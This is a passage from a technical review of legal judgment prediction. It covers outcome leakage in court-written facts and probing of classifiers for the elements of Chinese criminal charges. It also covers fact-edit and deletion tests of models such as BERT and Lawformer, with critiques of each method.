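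The facts in a judgment are the court's findings, which can be wrong. In 2004 a Chinese court convicted Che and another defendant of raping and murdering a girl, and a third defendant of giving false evidence. In 2025, after DNA had led the police to a different man, a court acquitted all three. The 2004 judgment presumably said that Che had committed the crime. A classifier given that account could not have detected any doubt about his guilt, because the court had already resolved it.

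Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* how this happens in ordinary litigation. The parties give competing accounts and revise them in reply to each other, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. The court then chooses between the versions and keeps the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. So a judgment can reveal the result without any telltale phrase. For example, if the facts section goes into detail about the date when an employee learned of her dismissal, the outcome probably depended on a time limit.

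In charge prediction, giveaway wording is wording specific to one offence. Wording that reveals guilt doesn't help a classifier choose among the 202 charges, because all the defendants are guilty. For example, the facts might say that a man secretly stole a wallet "for the purpose of illegal possession". The court had to decide whether he had that purpose, but the input already contains its conclusion. A classifier can match the phrase to theft without using the description of what the man did. A plain account of him reaching into a sleeping passenger's bag and taking the wallet would not include the phrase.

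Prosecutors' documents also contain giveaway wording. Lu and colleagues found facts sections which stated that the evidence was lawfully collected, true and sufficient, a statement that rules out a decision to drop the case for insufficient evidence. They had a language model flag such passages and two legal experts review and remove them. Another of their corrections may have added giveaways. Where a facts section was too brief to support the prosecutors' decision, the experts made minimal additions. They tried to preserve the original meaning, but they knew the decision and were making the facts fit it.

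Using the indictment as input would avoid the court's hindsight, but prosecutors write the indictment after they have decided to accuse. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that judgments are slanted too, because their fact descriptions follow the prosecution's narrative even in cases that end in acquittal. They argue that models learn to treat this narrative as neutral fact. This is plausible, but a model may also convict too often simply because almost all its training cases ended in conviction. One could separate the two causes by having a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each describe the same case from the same evidence, then checking whether the model's prediction changes.

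### Employment claims with the giveaways removed

The most detailed measurement of leakage so far comes from civil law. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They split 13,253 decisions into 33,158 claims, since one decision can cover several, such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. Each claim was labelled win, loss or other. Losses, which included claims the worker withdrew or settled, made up 48.8%.

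The models received a short description of the claim, averaging under six tokens (words or pieces of words), and a summary of the facts, averaging 81 tokens, rather than the full decisions. Language models wrote both, and the instructions for the fact summaries were designed to keep the outcome out. A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims using the full decisions.

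Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law then read the same short inputs, predicted the outcomes, and marked any claim whose text gave the outcome away. At least one of them marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%), even though the inputs had been summarised in a way that was meant to prevent such leaks. Nearly all the trained classifiers scored higher on the marked claims than on the rest. The exception was a model whose features were single words, so it could not use phrases such as "claimant failed to".

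The best model used 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek pick out the ones that plausibly disclosed the result, without showing it the outcomes or the best model's weights. It picked 200, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The best model gave large weights to these phrases more often than to the others. Watson and colleagues then ran three experiments with the list.

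| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 62.27 |
| Trained on the 200 giveaway phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Full model, phrases masked in the test claims | 60.85 |
| Retrained with the phrases masked | 61.62 |
| Law PhD students, same inputs | about 51 |

For comparison, always answering "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. A model using only the 200 phrases, 4% of the vocabulary, therefore achieves most of the full model's performance and scores higher than the lawyers. This is not evidence that it reasons better about the law, because the lawyers saw the same leaks but did not have 32,030 labelled examples to learn how often each kind of claim succeeds.

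The awkward result is the last experiment. If the giveaway phrases are so informative, why does removing them cost only 0.65 points?

Watson and colleagues conclude that the model uses leaks when they are present but can extract a genuine legal signal without them. This conclusion has some merit, because some phrases on the list are arguably not leaks. "Unauthorised deduction from" was a strong sign of a win, but it also names a type of wage claim. If wage claims often succeed, a lawyer could properly use that fact to predict the outcome before the hearing. Part of the 56.07 may therefore reflect the type of claim, in which case the leakage is smaller than the score suggests.

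The other explanation is that the mask missed much of the leakage. Masking "claimant failed to" has little effect if a neighbouring phrase such as "failed to establish" stays in, because the model can use either phrase to predict the outcome. Masking phrases also can't remove the effect of the judge's choice of which facts to include.

The check on the list is too weak to rule this out. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Only ten of the sampled phrases came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had passed as clean. Even if both reviewers had found all ten harmless, up to 26% of the 4,800 could still have been leaks, at 95% confidence. That is more than 1,200 phrases, six times the length of the list.

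The difference of 0.65 percentage points is also too small to interpret closely. On 1,128 claims, an accuracy of about 62% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing two models on the same claims may be more precise than that, but 0.65 points is about seven claims.

The experiment shows that the model can do without these 200 phrases, but not whether it then relies on the law or on other leakage. A useful further test would be to score the retrained model separately on the 289 marked claims and the 839 others. If it still did much better on the marked claims, the mask may have missed something, although those claims might also be easier for other reasons. Watson and colleagues report the gap between the two groups only for their main models.

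The study's method can be applied to charge prediction, but its figures should not be. Employment claims are won and lost in similar numbers, so the data contain both outcomes, and a phrase that reveals who won reveals nearly everything. Among convicted defendants, the giveaways are the names of offences and the formulaic wording used for them, which this study did not measure.

### Documents written before the decision

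A more direct approach is to replace the judgment's account of the facts with one written before the decision. This is possible for some cases at the European Court of Human Rights. When the court notifies a government of a complaint, it may publish a "communicated case", which summarises the facts and lists questions for the government, years before it reaches a decision. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, linked these documents to the eventual decisions. They trained one set of models on the early facts and another on the facts in the final judgments, using the same cases for both.

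Medvedeva and McBride report that the best model, a neural network called Hierarchical BERT, had an F1 of 0.92 on the facts from final judgments and 0.64 on the facts available before the judgment.

Not all of that drop is leakage. The early summary gives the events as the applicant described them, while the judgment also includes the government's side. A model that reads only the summary therefore loses the government's side as well as the hindsight. Exchanging documents thus removes too much information, while masking phrases tends to remove too little. The true effect can't be assumed to lie between the two studies' numbers, because they concern different courts and tasks.

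Medvedeva and colleagues discuss a similar result from an American study, which used complaints about lawyers' misconduct to predict whether the bar association would investigate. The complaint text gave an F1 of at most 0.52, and adding background information raised that to 0.55. Adding the codes that the association's intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70, so much of the useful information came from staff who had already begun to assess the case.

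How much leakage matters depends on what the classifier is for. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols propose separate names for three tasks. Outcome identification finds a verdict that the text states. Outcome-based judgement categorisation sorts judgments by outcome when the text doesn't state it. Outcome forecasting predicts the outcome from material that existed before the decision. Charge prediction on CAIL2018 is categorisation. Leakage is harmless, and may even be useful, to somebody organising an archive of old judgments, but it makes the published accuracy irrelevant to a defendant awaiting trial.

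Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions, 78 of them on Chinese cases, and found only 12 with data suitable for forecasting. Seven of the 12 used text, and only one of those was more than 70% accurate. It reached 75% on the human rights court's early summaries. A later study with similar but less data reached 65% to 68%.

Before a criminal trial there is usually no neutral statement of facts to give the classifier, only witness statements, recordings and forensic reports, which the defendant may dispute. To address this gap, *Legal fact prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate task of predicting, from the evidence, the facts that the court will find. A charge classifier could then work from the predicted facts.

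Predicting the facts from the evidence would put the input at the right point in time and expose uncertainty about the evidence, which is missing from finished findings. But if the training targets come from judgments, the fact predictor will learn to write like a court that has already decided. It might turn a disputed statement about the wallet into "for the purpose of illegal possession", and the charge classifier would respond to that phrase as before. The fact predictor's training data would also lack the cases that prosecutors dropped. Anyone who tries this should therefore check the final charge and also check the predicted facts against the evidence for each element.

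### Inspecting a dataset

The person responsible can look for most of these faults before training a model. They need the data, a description of how it was collected, and some hours of two lawyers' time.

1. Establish who wrote each text, when, and what they had already decided. Then find out how many cases dropped out before that point and on what grounds. If the grounds are unknown, record that.
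2. For each element and each justification, count the training cases in which it decides the matter in the defendant's favour. Where the count is zero, the data cannot have taught the classifier to acquit on that ground, however many cases there are.
3. Work out the scores of a system that always convicts and of one that always names the commonest charge. Report them next to the classifier's, with the errors on guilty and innocent people kept separate.
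4. Give the two lawyers a random sample of inputs and have them independently mark wording that states the result, names the offence or asserts an element as a conclusion. Publish how often they agree.
5. Mask the marked wording, retrain, and compare the scores on marked and unmarked cases. Check a random sample of the phrases that nobody flagged as well. If 300 of them contain no leak, the share among the rest is probably below 1%. Ten are far too few.
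6. Test the classifier on documents from the stage at which people will use it. For a language model, choose cases decided after its training ended, because Watson and colleagues warn that it may otherwise have read the published judgment and simply remember the result.

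## Finding out whether the model's representations contain the elements

Researchers have to test a classifier itself to find out what it learned, because the training data only show what it could have learned. An and colleagues propose three requirements for a classifier. It should be selective, identifying which parts of a fact description bear on the elements. It should be sensitive, so that its prediction changes when a small difference in the facts makes another charge correct. And it should presume innocence until the facts meet all four elements. They tested sensitivity and the presumption of innocence by editing and deleting facts, and examined selectivity through the intermediate values that the models compute when making a prediction.

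They trained five models on CAIL2018 with 462 innocent cases added.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 82.4% | 59.8% |
| TopJudge | 82.7% | 60.6% |
| FewShot | 82.9% | 71.7% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 81.9% |
| Lawformer | 91.0% | 83.8% |

These scores don't involve the elements, because CAIL2018 labels whole cases. An and colleagues therefore needed a second set of labels, for individual sentences.

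### Labelling sentences by element

Two law graduate students read 685 cases covering seven charges that are hard to tell apart in practice: traffic accident, negligent homicide, robbery, forcible seizure, corruption, misappropriation of funds and misappropriation of public funds. Each charge had between 94 and 100 cases. The students knew the charge in each case and labelled every sentence with any elements it related to. A sentence could have several labels. They linked 2,254 sentences to conduct, 1,161 to the mental state, 1,110 to the object and 805 to the subject. Another 4,585 sentences, nearly seven per case, related to no element.

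The labels record which element a sentence is about, not whether that element is met. "He meant to keep the wallet" and "he meant to hand it back" are both about the mental state, although the first suggests theft and the second innocence. The 685 cases are of little use for studying this difference because each has a charge.

The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Kappa corrects for the fact that two people sometimes choose the same label by luck. If Pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

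κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

For example, two annotators who agree on 82% of sentences, where chance alone would produce 50%, have a kappa of (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* lists the usual bands for medical use, which put this at the low end of "substantial" agreement, but calls them arbitrary. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, the standard formula also assumes that each item belongs to exactly one category. An and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to sentences with several labels. In any case, the students disagreed often enough that no program could be expected to match their labels perfectly.

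### How the probe works

A charge classifier has an encoder, which turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final layer, which uses the vectors to score the charges. A probe is a second, much simpler classifier trained to predict something else from the encoder's vectors.

1. They trained the model on charges and then froze its encoder, so that nothing in it could change.
2. They ran the fact descriptions through the encoder to get a vector for every word.
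3. They averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence. For a sentence of *m* words with vectors h₁, …, hₘ, the sentence vector is s = (h₁ + … + hₘ) / m.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the students' labels from s. A linear classifier can only multiply the numbers in s by weights and add them up, so the encoder must already have done any complicated work.
5. They split the data into five parts, trained the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.
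6. They compared the result with labels handed out at random, in proportion to how common each label was.

They also ran the probe on three language models that had never been trained on charges: BERT and Lawformer in their original state, and ELMo, an older model. The table gives the F1 scores for three of the seven charges.

| Encoder | Traffic accident | Robbery | Misappropriation of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
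| Random labels | 19.3 | 26.9 | 22.6 |
| TopJudge | 72.9 | 55.0 | 67.1 |
| FewShot | 81.6 | 56.0 | 68.6 |
| BiLSTM | 84.7 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| BERT | 84.9 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Lawformer | 83.8 | 60.9 | 73.0 |
| ELMo, no charge training | 84.9 | 59.9 | 75.7 |
| BERT, no charge training | 85.8 | 63.8 | 74.6 |
| Lawformer, no charge training | 85.9 | 63.6 | 75.9 |

Every model did much better than the random labels on these charges and on the other four. An and colleagues conclude that the charge classifiers have learned to identify the elements and so meet the first requirement.

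The bottom rows cast doubt on this. BERT and Lawformer both scored higher before they were trained on charges than afterwards, for all seven charges, mostly by one to five points. So whatever the probe detects in these two models did not come from learning charges. An and colleagues suggest that ordinary word meaning is often enough. Someone who knows no law can still tell that a phrase about a car hitting something describes conduct rather than who was involved. Pretraining on legal documents doesn't seem to help much either, since the original Lawformer, which was trained on Chinese legal cases, did about as well as the original BERT.

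The probe scores also have little to do with how well a model predicts charges. The scores for BiLSTM and BERT are within half a point of each other on all three charges in the table, but BERT's macro-F1 on charge prediction is 22 points higher.

### "Did not pay back money"

An and colleagues attribute the probe's worse scores after training on charges to shortcuts, such as the repayment phrase that caused Lawformer's error in the case of B, who failed to repay after being investigated. They contrast B with A, who used a position at a company to keep 131,000 yuan of its money and had not paid it back. In A's case, the phrase does bear on the conduct element of misappropriation. They argue that training reinforces a model's association between such phrases and a charge, and that the probe then wrongly treats the phrases as evidence of an element.

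A fault of this kind should produce false alarms, which lower precision more than recall. An and colleagues report this pattern, and their averages over the seven charges support it. Training lowered BERT's precision by 5.3 points and its recall by 2.1, and Lawformer's by 3.4 and 1.6. But for misappropriation of funds, the charge in the example, recall fell more than precision. BERT lost 2.7 points of precision and 5.8 of recall, and Lawformer lost 2.1 and 3.4. The larger problem for that charge was that the probe missed sentences that do bear on an element, and giving too much weight to the repayment phrase does not explain those misses.

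An encoder trained only to name charges may also gradually lose details that don't help with that task. To test this, one could collect many sentences about unpaid money, some from before the investigation and some from after it, and count the probe's errors on Lawformer with and without charge training. An and colleagues give an example but don't count the errors.

The law behind the example is also more complicated than they suggest. Under Article 272, in the National People's Congress translation, keeping a relatively large sum for more than three months is only one way to commit the offence. Someone who repays within three months is still guilty if the sum was relatively large and was used for profitable activities, and using the money for illegal activities is another way to commit the offence. An older version of the article, also from the National People's Congress, prescribed three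 to ten years in prison if a relatively large sum was "not returned". B's failure to repay could therefore have affected the sentence, even though it had no bearing on guilt. TopJudge predicts the prison term as well as the charge, so the phrase may have been a shortcut for predicting the charge but a good clue for predicting the term.

### Information that the model has but does not use

The more serious problem is that a high probe score does not establish that the classifier relies on the information the probe recovers. An and colleagues follow earlier work in treating a high score as a sign of such reliance. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, however, researchers train the probe separately, after the original model is finished, and the original model's predictions play no part in the probe's score. The score shows that the information can be extracted from the vectors,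 but the final layer, which predicts the charge, may not use it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show how easily this happens. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet when they probed one of the models for the tense of other sentences, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same model was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the probe was right 82.9% of the time.

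Much of this information was in the word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started a model of the same design from random vectors and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still better than chance. In another test, on artificial strings of letters, models retained information about a letter that was scattered at random and was useless for the task.

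When a classifier is trained on convictions, adult age is much like tense in this experiment, because it does not help the classifier choose between theft and fraud. A probe might still find the sentences about age, because phrases like "born in" and "years old" are easy to recognise.

### Controls that would strengthen the test

Random labels are a very weak baseline. A better comparison is a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, with no encoder. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, included one when they probed three small language models for 26 fact patterns from American trade-secret law, such as whether the plaintiff took security measures. Both the probes and the word-based classifier distinguished passages with and without each pattern almost perfectly, so Zhang and Ashley say that their result does not separate the legal fact from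 the wording that expresses it. They recommend adding passages that change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. The equivalent for theft would be pairs of sentences about keeping and returning a wallet, labelled by whether the mental element is met.

A probe can also learn patterns without much help from the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving each distinct word a random label and training the probe on those labels. They subtract its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. An and colleagues also assigned random labels for their baseline, but did not train a probe on them. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of words better than properties of sentences, for which he suggests control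 data like the past-tense pairs. Here, that could mean training a classifier only on charges that require the same mental state and then probing it for that element. If the score were as high as before, the reason could not be that the element helps tell charges apart.

Scoring one student's labels against the other's would also help, by giving a reasonable upper limit for a probe's score. Without that limit, a probe score of about 60 on robbery could mean either that the encoders represent the elements poorly or that the students often disagreed.

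None of these controls shows whether the classifier uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the prediction changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's ability to predict words. They trained a probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. A probe could identify parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and removing that information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also tell where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce word prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict which ones mattered for word prediction. The same procedure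 would work on a charge classifier. Researchers would remove what the probe uses to find mental-state sentences and check how many predicted charges change.

The choice of probe matters because the most accurate one may find the wrong direction in the model's representations. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth. They then took the part of one person's representation that the probe read and replaced it with another person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the model's answers were no closer to the second person's decade of birth than if nothing had been replaced. A probe with a penalty on large weights was less accurate at reading the year, but replacing the part that it read roughly halved the error. An intervention may therefore have no effect only because the researchers used a bad probe.

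In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of language models that judge Chinese criminal charges. They built pairs of cases that differ in one legally decisive condition, so that the facts establish the charge in only one of them. From pairs that Qwen3-8B judged correctly, they calculated the average difference between its representations of the two versions. They then added this difference to its representations of new cases that it had wrongly called guilty. Its preference for "guilty" fell, most clearly around layer 22, while random changes of the same size had smaller and less stable effects. Changes fitted to each case reversed between 71% and 83% of the wrong verdicts.

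This is better evidence than a probe score, because the changes altered the model's verdict. But the same changes weakened its verdict in matching cases where the facts did establish the charge. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards acquittal, unrelated to the missing element.

### What a pass is worth

A classifier that passes the probing test has kept enough of each sentence's meaning for a simple program to identify what the sentence is about. This is useful to a developer building a tool to sort a case file by element, but it should have almost no bearing on whether to trust the predicted charges, because BERT passes the test before it is trained on any charges.

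Ravichander and colleagues argue that a low probe score can be more informative than a high one, because a model can hardly check an element if it has lost the relevant information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an exception in image models that count objects, where some internal representations influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

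An and colleagues caution that being selective on their data does not mean that the models conform to the Four Elements Theory. Their deletion experiments support this caution, because all five models passed the probing test, yet each usually predicted the same charge after the researchers deleted every sentence about one of the elements.

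## Changing or removing the facts that decide the charge

Changing the facts and checking whether the predicted charge changes is a more direct test of what a classifier relies on. An and colleagues did this with the five models they had probed, first adding a fact that should make a different charge correct and then deleting an element. Anyone who can run a model can repeat both tests without access to its internals.

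### The decisive-fact edit

A decisive-fact edit starts from a real case and two charges that differ in one element. Somebody with legal training changes that element in the facts and leaves the rest alone. Let x be the original text, with charge y, and x′ the edited text, for which the law requires charge y′. A classifier f that applies the element should give

f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′

An and colleagues used three pairs of charges. For each pair, they drew 200 random cases from data kept out of training and wrote two edited versions of each, one with wording common in such cases and one with uncommon wording.

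| Original charge | Charge after the edit | Common wording | Uncommon wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible seizure | Robbery | armed with a knife | armed with a baton |
| Theft | Robbery | hurt pursuers with a switchblade | spray the security guards with pepper |
| Traffic accident | Negligent homicide | on a road closed for construction | on a road where the sewer is being repaired |

Forcible seizure means openly grabbing property, for example pulling a handbag off somebody's shoulder and running. *From Graph to Word Bag* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls it "snatch" and distinguishes it, as violence against property, from theft, which involves no violence, and robbery, which involves violence against people.

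The two wordings are meant to distinguish legal knowledge from memorized phrases. Legally, a knife and a baton are both weapons. A model that responds to "knife" but not "baton" has probably learned to associate the word "knife" with robbery.

### Whether the law requires a new charge

The test is only as good as its answer key, so each edit needs checking against the law.

The first edit relies on the second paragraph of Article 267 of the Criminal Law, under which a person who commits forcible seizure while carrying a lethal weapon is liable for robbery. An and colleagues explain the rule by the coercion that a weapon can exert on the victim, but the paragraph does not require the victim to see it. Under a 2000 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, guns, explosives, controlled knives and other implements that individuals may not carry always count as weapons. Any other implement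 counts only if the person carried it in order to commit a crime. A dagger therefore always counts, but whether an ordinary baton or a kitchen knife counts depends on why the defendant had it. The phrase "armed with" suggests that the defendant carried the baton to commit a crime, so robbery is the better charge for both wordings, though it is slightly easier to contest for the baton.

The second edit relies on Article 269, which makes a thief liable for robbery if they use or threaten violence on the spot to keep the goods, resist arrest or destroy evidence. Using pepper spray or a switchblade while getting away meets this rule. The edit works less well in a file that describes five thefts on five dates, because violence during one of them turns only that one into robbery. It does not work if the police arrested the thief at home a week later, unless it also changes the account of the arrest.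 An and colleagues drew their cases at random and do not report excluding either kind of file.

The traffic edit is the weakest. According to another interpretation that the court issued in 2000, the crime of causing a traffic accident covers places under public traffic management. Elsewhere, a driver who kills somebody may be liable for negligent homicide or for a workplace safety offence. A road closed for construction is probably outside public traffic management, but a road where workers are repairing a sewer may well still be open to cars, in which case the original charge remains correct. Causing a traffic accident can also be a crime when somebody is seriously injured but nobody dies, and adding a building site to such a case doesn't make it a homicide.

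### The knife and the baton

BERT kept the old charge in 29 of the 200 forcible seizure cases (14.5%) after An and colleagues added "armed with a knife", and in 176 (88.0%) after they added "armed with a baton" instead. The table gives the share of cases in which each model kept the old charge, so lower is better.

| Model | Knife | Baton | Switchblade | Pepper spray | Closed road | Sewer repair |
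|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 45.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 63.5% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| FewShot | 91.0% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| BiLSTM | 83.0% | 82.5% | 47.0% | 77.5% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 88.0% | 26.0% | 88.0% | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Lawformer | 48.0% | 84.0% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |

With 200 cases, sampling error is at most about seven percentage points either way, so BERT's gap of 73.5 points between knife and baton is not due to chance. The slight legal difference between the two weapons can't explain it either. BERT evidently learned to associate knives with robbery but did not learn the rule about weapons. It showed the same gap between the switchblade and the pepper spray.

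BiLSTM and FewShot failed on both weapon edits. BiLSTM responded to the switchblade in about half the theft cases, but FewShot kept the original charge at least 83.5% of the time on every edit. This surprised An and colleagues, because FewShot predicts legal attributes along with the charge. They suggest that ten attributes are too few for more than 200 charges, and point out that none of the ten covers whether a road is public. Lawformer, the most accurate of the five models on ordinary cases, still predicted "forcible seizure" for nearly half the defendants who carried a knife.

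The models kept the old charge in 79.5% to 98.0% of the traffic cases. An and colleagues conclude that some models completely fail to recognise the difference. That conclusion is too harsh, given the doubts about the legal basis. The closed-road test is the better of the two, but even there the charge should have stayed the same in an unknown number of the 200 cases.

An and colleagues' scoring is also incomplete, because it counts only whether a model keeps the old charge. A program that answered "robbery" to everything would score a perfect 0% on the first four columns. A model that switched from theft to intentional injury in response to the switchblade would also get credit, although the right answer was robbery.

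The table also doesn't show how often each model recognised the *unedited* cases, which matters because forcible seizure is rare and hard to identify. In Li and colleagues' training data, thefts outnumbered forcible seizures by 80 to 1. Their breakdown of errors for one pretrained model, Electra, shows that it named the right charge in only 355 of 1,000 forcible seizure cases, and called 376 of them theft and 244 robbery. (The breakdown implies a lower overall accuracy than the 88.8% they report for the model, so the exact counts may be off.) If TopJudge had similar trouble, it had already misclassified some of the cases in which it "changed" its answer before they were edited. This can't explain away BERT's result, since its score on the baton cases shows that it could recognise most of the 200 as forcible seizure.

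### Deleting an element

For the deletion test, An and colleagues used the 685 cases that the law students had labelled sentence by sentence. They removed every sentence about one element, gave the models the remaining text, and counted how often the predicted charge stayed the same. They treated "innocent" as the right answer for every shortened text.

| | Subject removed | Mental state removed | Conduct removed | Object removed |
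|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 84.4% | 77.7% | 57.2% | 69.3% |
| TopJudge | 77.2% | 66.6% | 57.4% | 64.4% |
| FewShot | 82.6% | 75.3% | 61.9% | 74.0% |
| BERT | 92.0% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 82.6% |
| Lawformer | 92.4% | 88.0% | 71.2% | 84.1% |
| Sentences removed per case | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Lawformer kept the charge in 92.4% of cases when every sentence about the subject was removed, and in 71.2% when every sentence about conduct was removed. In some of the remaining 28.8%, the model switched to another charge rather than predicting an acquittal.

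The deletions did affect the models' probabilities. Lawformer gave "innocent" a higher probability after each kind of deletion, but rarely high enough to change its answer. When the subject, the object or the mental state was deleted, its confidence in the original charge mostly stayed above 80%. Only deleting the conduct sentences lowered it much.

BERT and Lawformer, the two most accurate models, kept the charge more often than the other three in every column. This may mean that the better a model gets at matching courts' decisions, the less its predictions depend on any particular element, or that weaker models are less stable and change their answers after any disturbance. The last row of the table, calculated from the students' label counts, is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Predictions changed most when An and colleagues removed the most text and least when they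 removed the least. The pattern isn't exact, since deleting the object changed more predictions than deleting the mental state but removed slightly fewer sentences. Still, the amount of text removed could account for a good part of the differences between columns.

### How much the deletions prove

The 92.4% in the first column is weak evidence against Lawformer, because it is sensible to keep the charge when a file does not mention the defendant's age. The omission gives no reason to think that the defendant is a child. Nearly all defendants are adults, the police check identity documents, and a court that had doubts would ask.

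The objection is weaker for offences that only certain people can commit. Corruption and misappropriation of public funds normally require a state functionary, and misappropriation of funds requires somebody who works for a company or other organisation. All three are among the seven charges in the test. If a text describes a man moving money from an office account into his own but omits his job, nobody can tell which of these offences he committed, if any. The table pools the seven charges, so it doesn't separate cases where leaving out facts about the subject is harmless from those where it matters.

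The mental state raises a different difficulty because judges usually infer intent from conduct. Suppose the man who took the sleeping passenger's wallet went on to spend the money. Even without the sentence stating his intent, any court would find that he meant to keep it. In the case of the passenger who picks up a dropped wallet and gets off to look for its owner, the outward acts are ambiguous, so removing the sentence about his purpose leaves his intent unclear. Only texts of the second kind test what An and colleagues wanted to test, and they are probably a minority among convictions.

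One sentence may also carry several elements. "Wang, the company's cashier, transferred 50,000 yuan of its money to his own account" concerns the subject, the conduct and the object together, so removing it to delete the subject also deletes the other two. This makes the models' behaviour look worse, since they kept predicting the same charges after the text had lost more elements than the column headings suggest. Labelling errors make it look less bad. The students often disagreed, and a sentence that they failed to label stayed in the text and may have supplied the missing element.

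These objections are weakest against the conduct column, because a text in which nobody does anything can't establish a robbery. The remaining text may still reveal the charge, for instance through the value of the stolen phone, the victim's injuries or a phrase that names the offence, and a reader who knew that the file came from a conviction would do well to guess robbery. A classifier trained almost entirely on convictions has learned to make the same guess. The guess is reasonable as a prediction of what a court decided, but it is a bad answer to whether the text proves a crime, which is what someone using the classifier to assess guilt wants to know.

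The models also had little chance to learn to check elements. Only about 231 innocent cases were used in training, and these came from prosecutors' decisions, so the training data included a few complete accounts of innocent people's cases but no judgments with missing elements. This is a good reason not to conclude that such models can't learn to check elements, though it doesn't change how these five behave when an element is missing.

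### Controls that would settle more

Shortened texts differ from anything in the training data, and their choppiness alone might change a model's prediction. Deleting the same number of words from sentences that concern no element would control for this, and the labelled cases contain plenty of such sentences. If Lawformer predicted the same charge in 93% of cases after one or two irrelevant sentences were deleted, the 92.4% for the subject would mean that the sentences about the subject made almost no difference to the prediction. A figure of 99% for the irrelevant sentences would mean that those about the subject made some difference.

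A second control is to state that an element is not met, rather than leaving it out. For theft, one version of the file gives the defendant's age as thirty, one omits it, and one gives it as thirteen. A model may reasonably treat the first two alike, but it should not predict theft for the third. Comparing its predictions on the second and third versions shows whether it makes sensible assumptions about unstated facts or ignores age.

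Lawyers should judge the same shortened texts without seeing the originals. Lawformer's 88.0% is unremarkable if they too would convict in 90% of the files that lack the mental-state sentences, but alarming if they would convict in only 30%. Their answers would replace the assumption that every deletion calls for an acquittal and correct the answer key for the traffic edits.

Edits that add text also need a comparison, since any insertion might change a prediction. *J&H* (2025), a robustness test for language models that name Chinese charges, includes the insertion "It was a fine day." It also replaces the words that express the four elements with everyday synonyms, which legal experts chose so that the law would not change. *LexFlip* (2026) needs a comparison too. It tests whether automatic measures of legal meaning react to changes such as replacing the French *doit* ("must") with *peut*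 ("may"). According to its limitations section, such an edit isolates the intended change only when paired with a meaning-preserving paraphrase, a control the test doesn't yet have.

For the weapon edits, a useful comparison would mention a knife that has no legal importance, such as one in the bag of a victim who works as a cook. If BERT answered "robbery" to that too, its good score on the knife cases would not come from applying the law. The edits should also run in reverse, from robbery to forcible seizure. All three of An and colleagues' edits lead to a charge that generally carries a heavier sentence, so a model that predicts a more serious charge whenever a text contains an unusual detail would score well on them. Counting a pair as correct only when the model gets both versions right would stop such a model from scoring well, along with the program that always answers "robbery".

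### Later tests of language models

Wang and colleagues have applied several of these controls to language models. Unlike in ordinary charge prediction, the model receives the facts and a named charge and decides whether the facts establish it. They made their paired cases by having a language model rewrite each of 20,055 convictions from CAIL2018 so that one condition for conviction was no longer met, such as an element of the offence, the absence of self-defence, or the defendant's age or sanity. They instructed the rewriting model to make the new fact cover every act that would support the charge, which avoids the problem of the five thefts. They also prohibited phrases like "not guilty".

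Automatic checks left 12,564 pairs. Two criminal law students read each pair independently and a law professor settled their disagreements, which left 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges. The students agreed on 88% of the pairs, but they would often have agreed by chance because they accepted most pairs. The published counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.5 at best, so trained readers often disagree about whether an edit really removes the charge.

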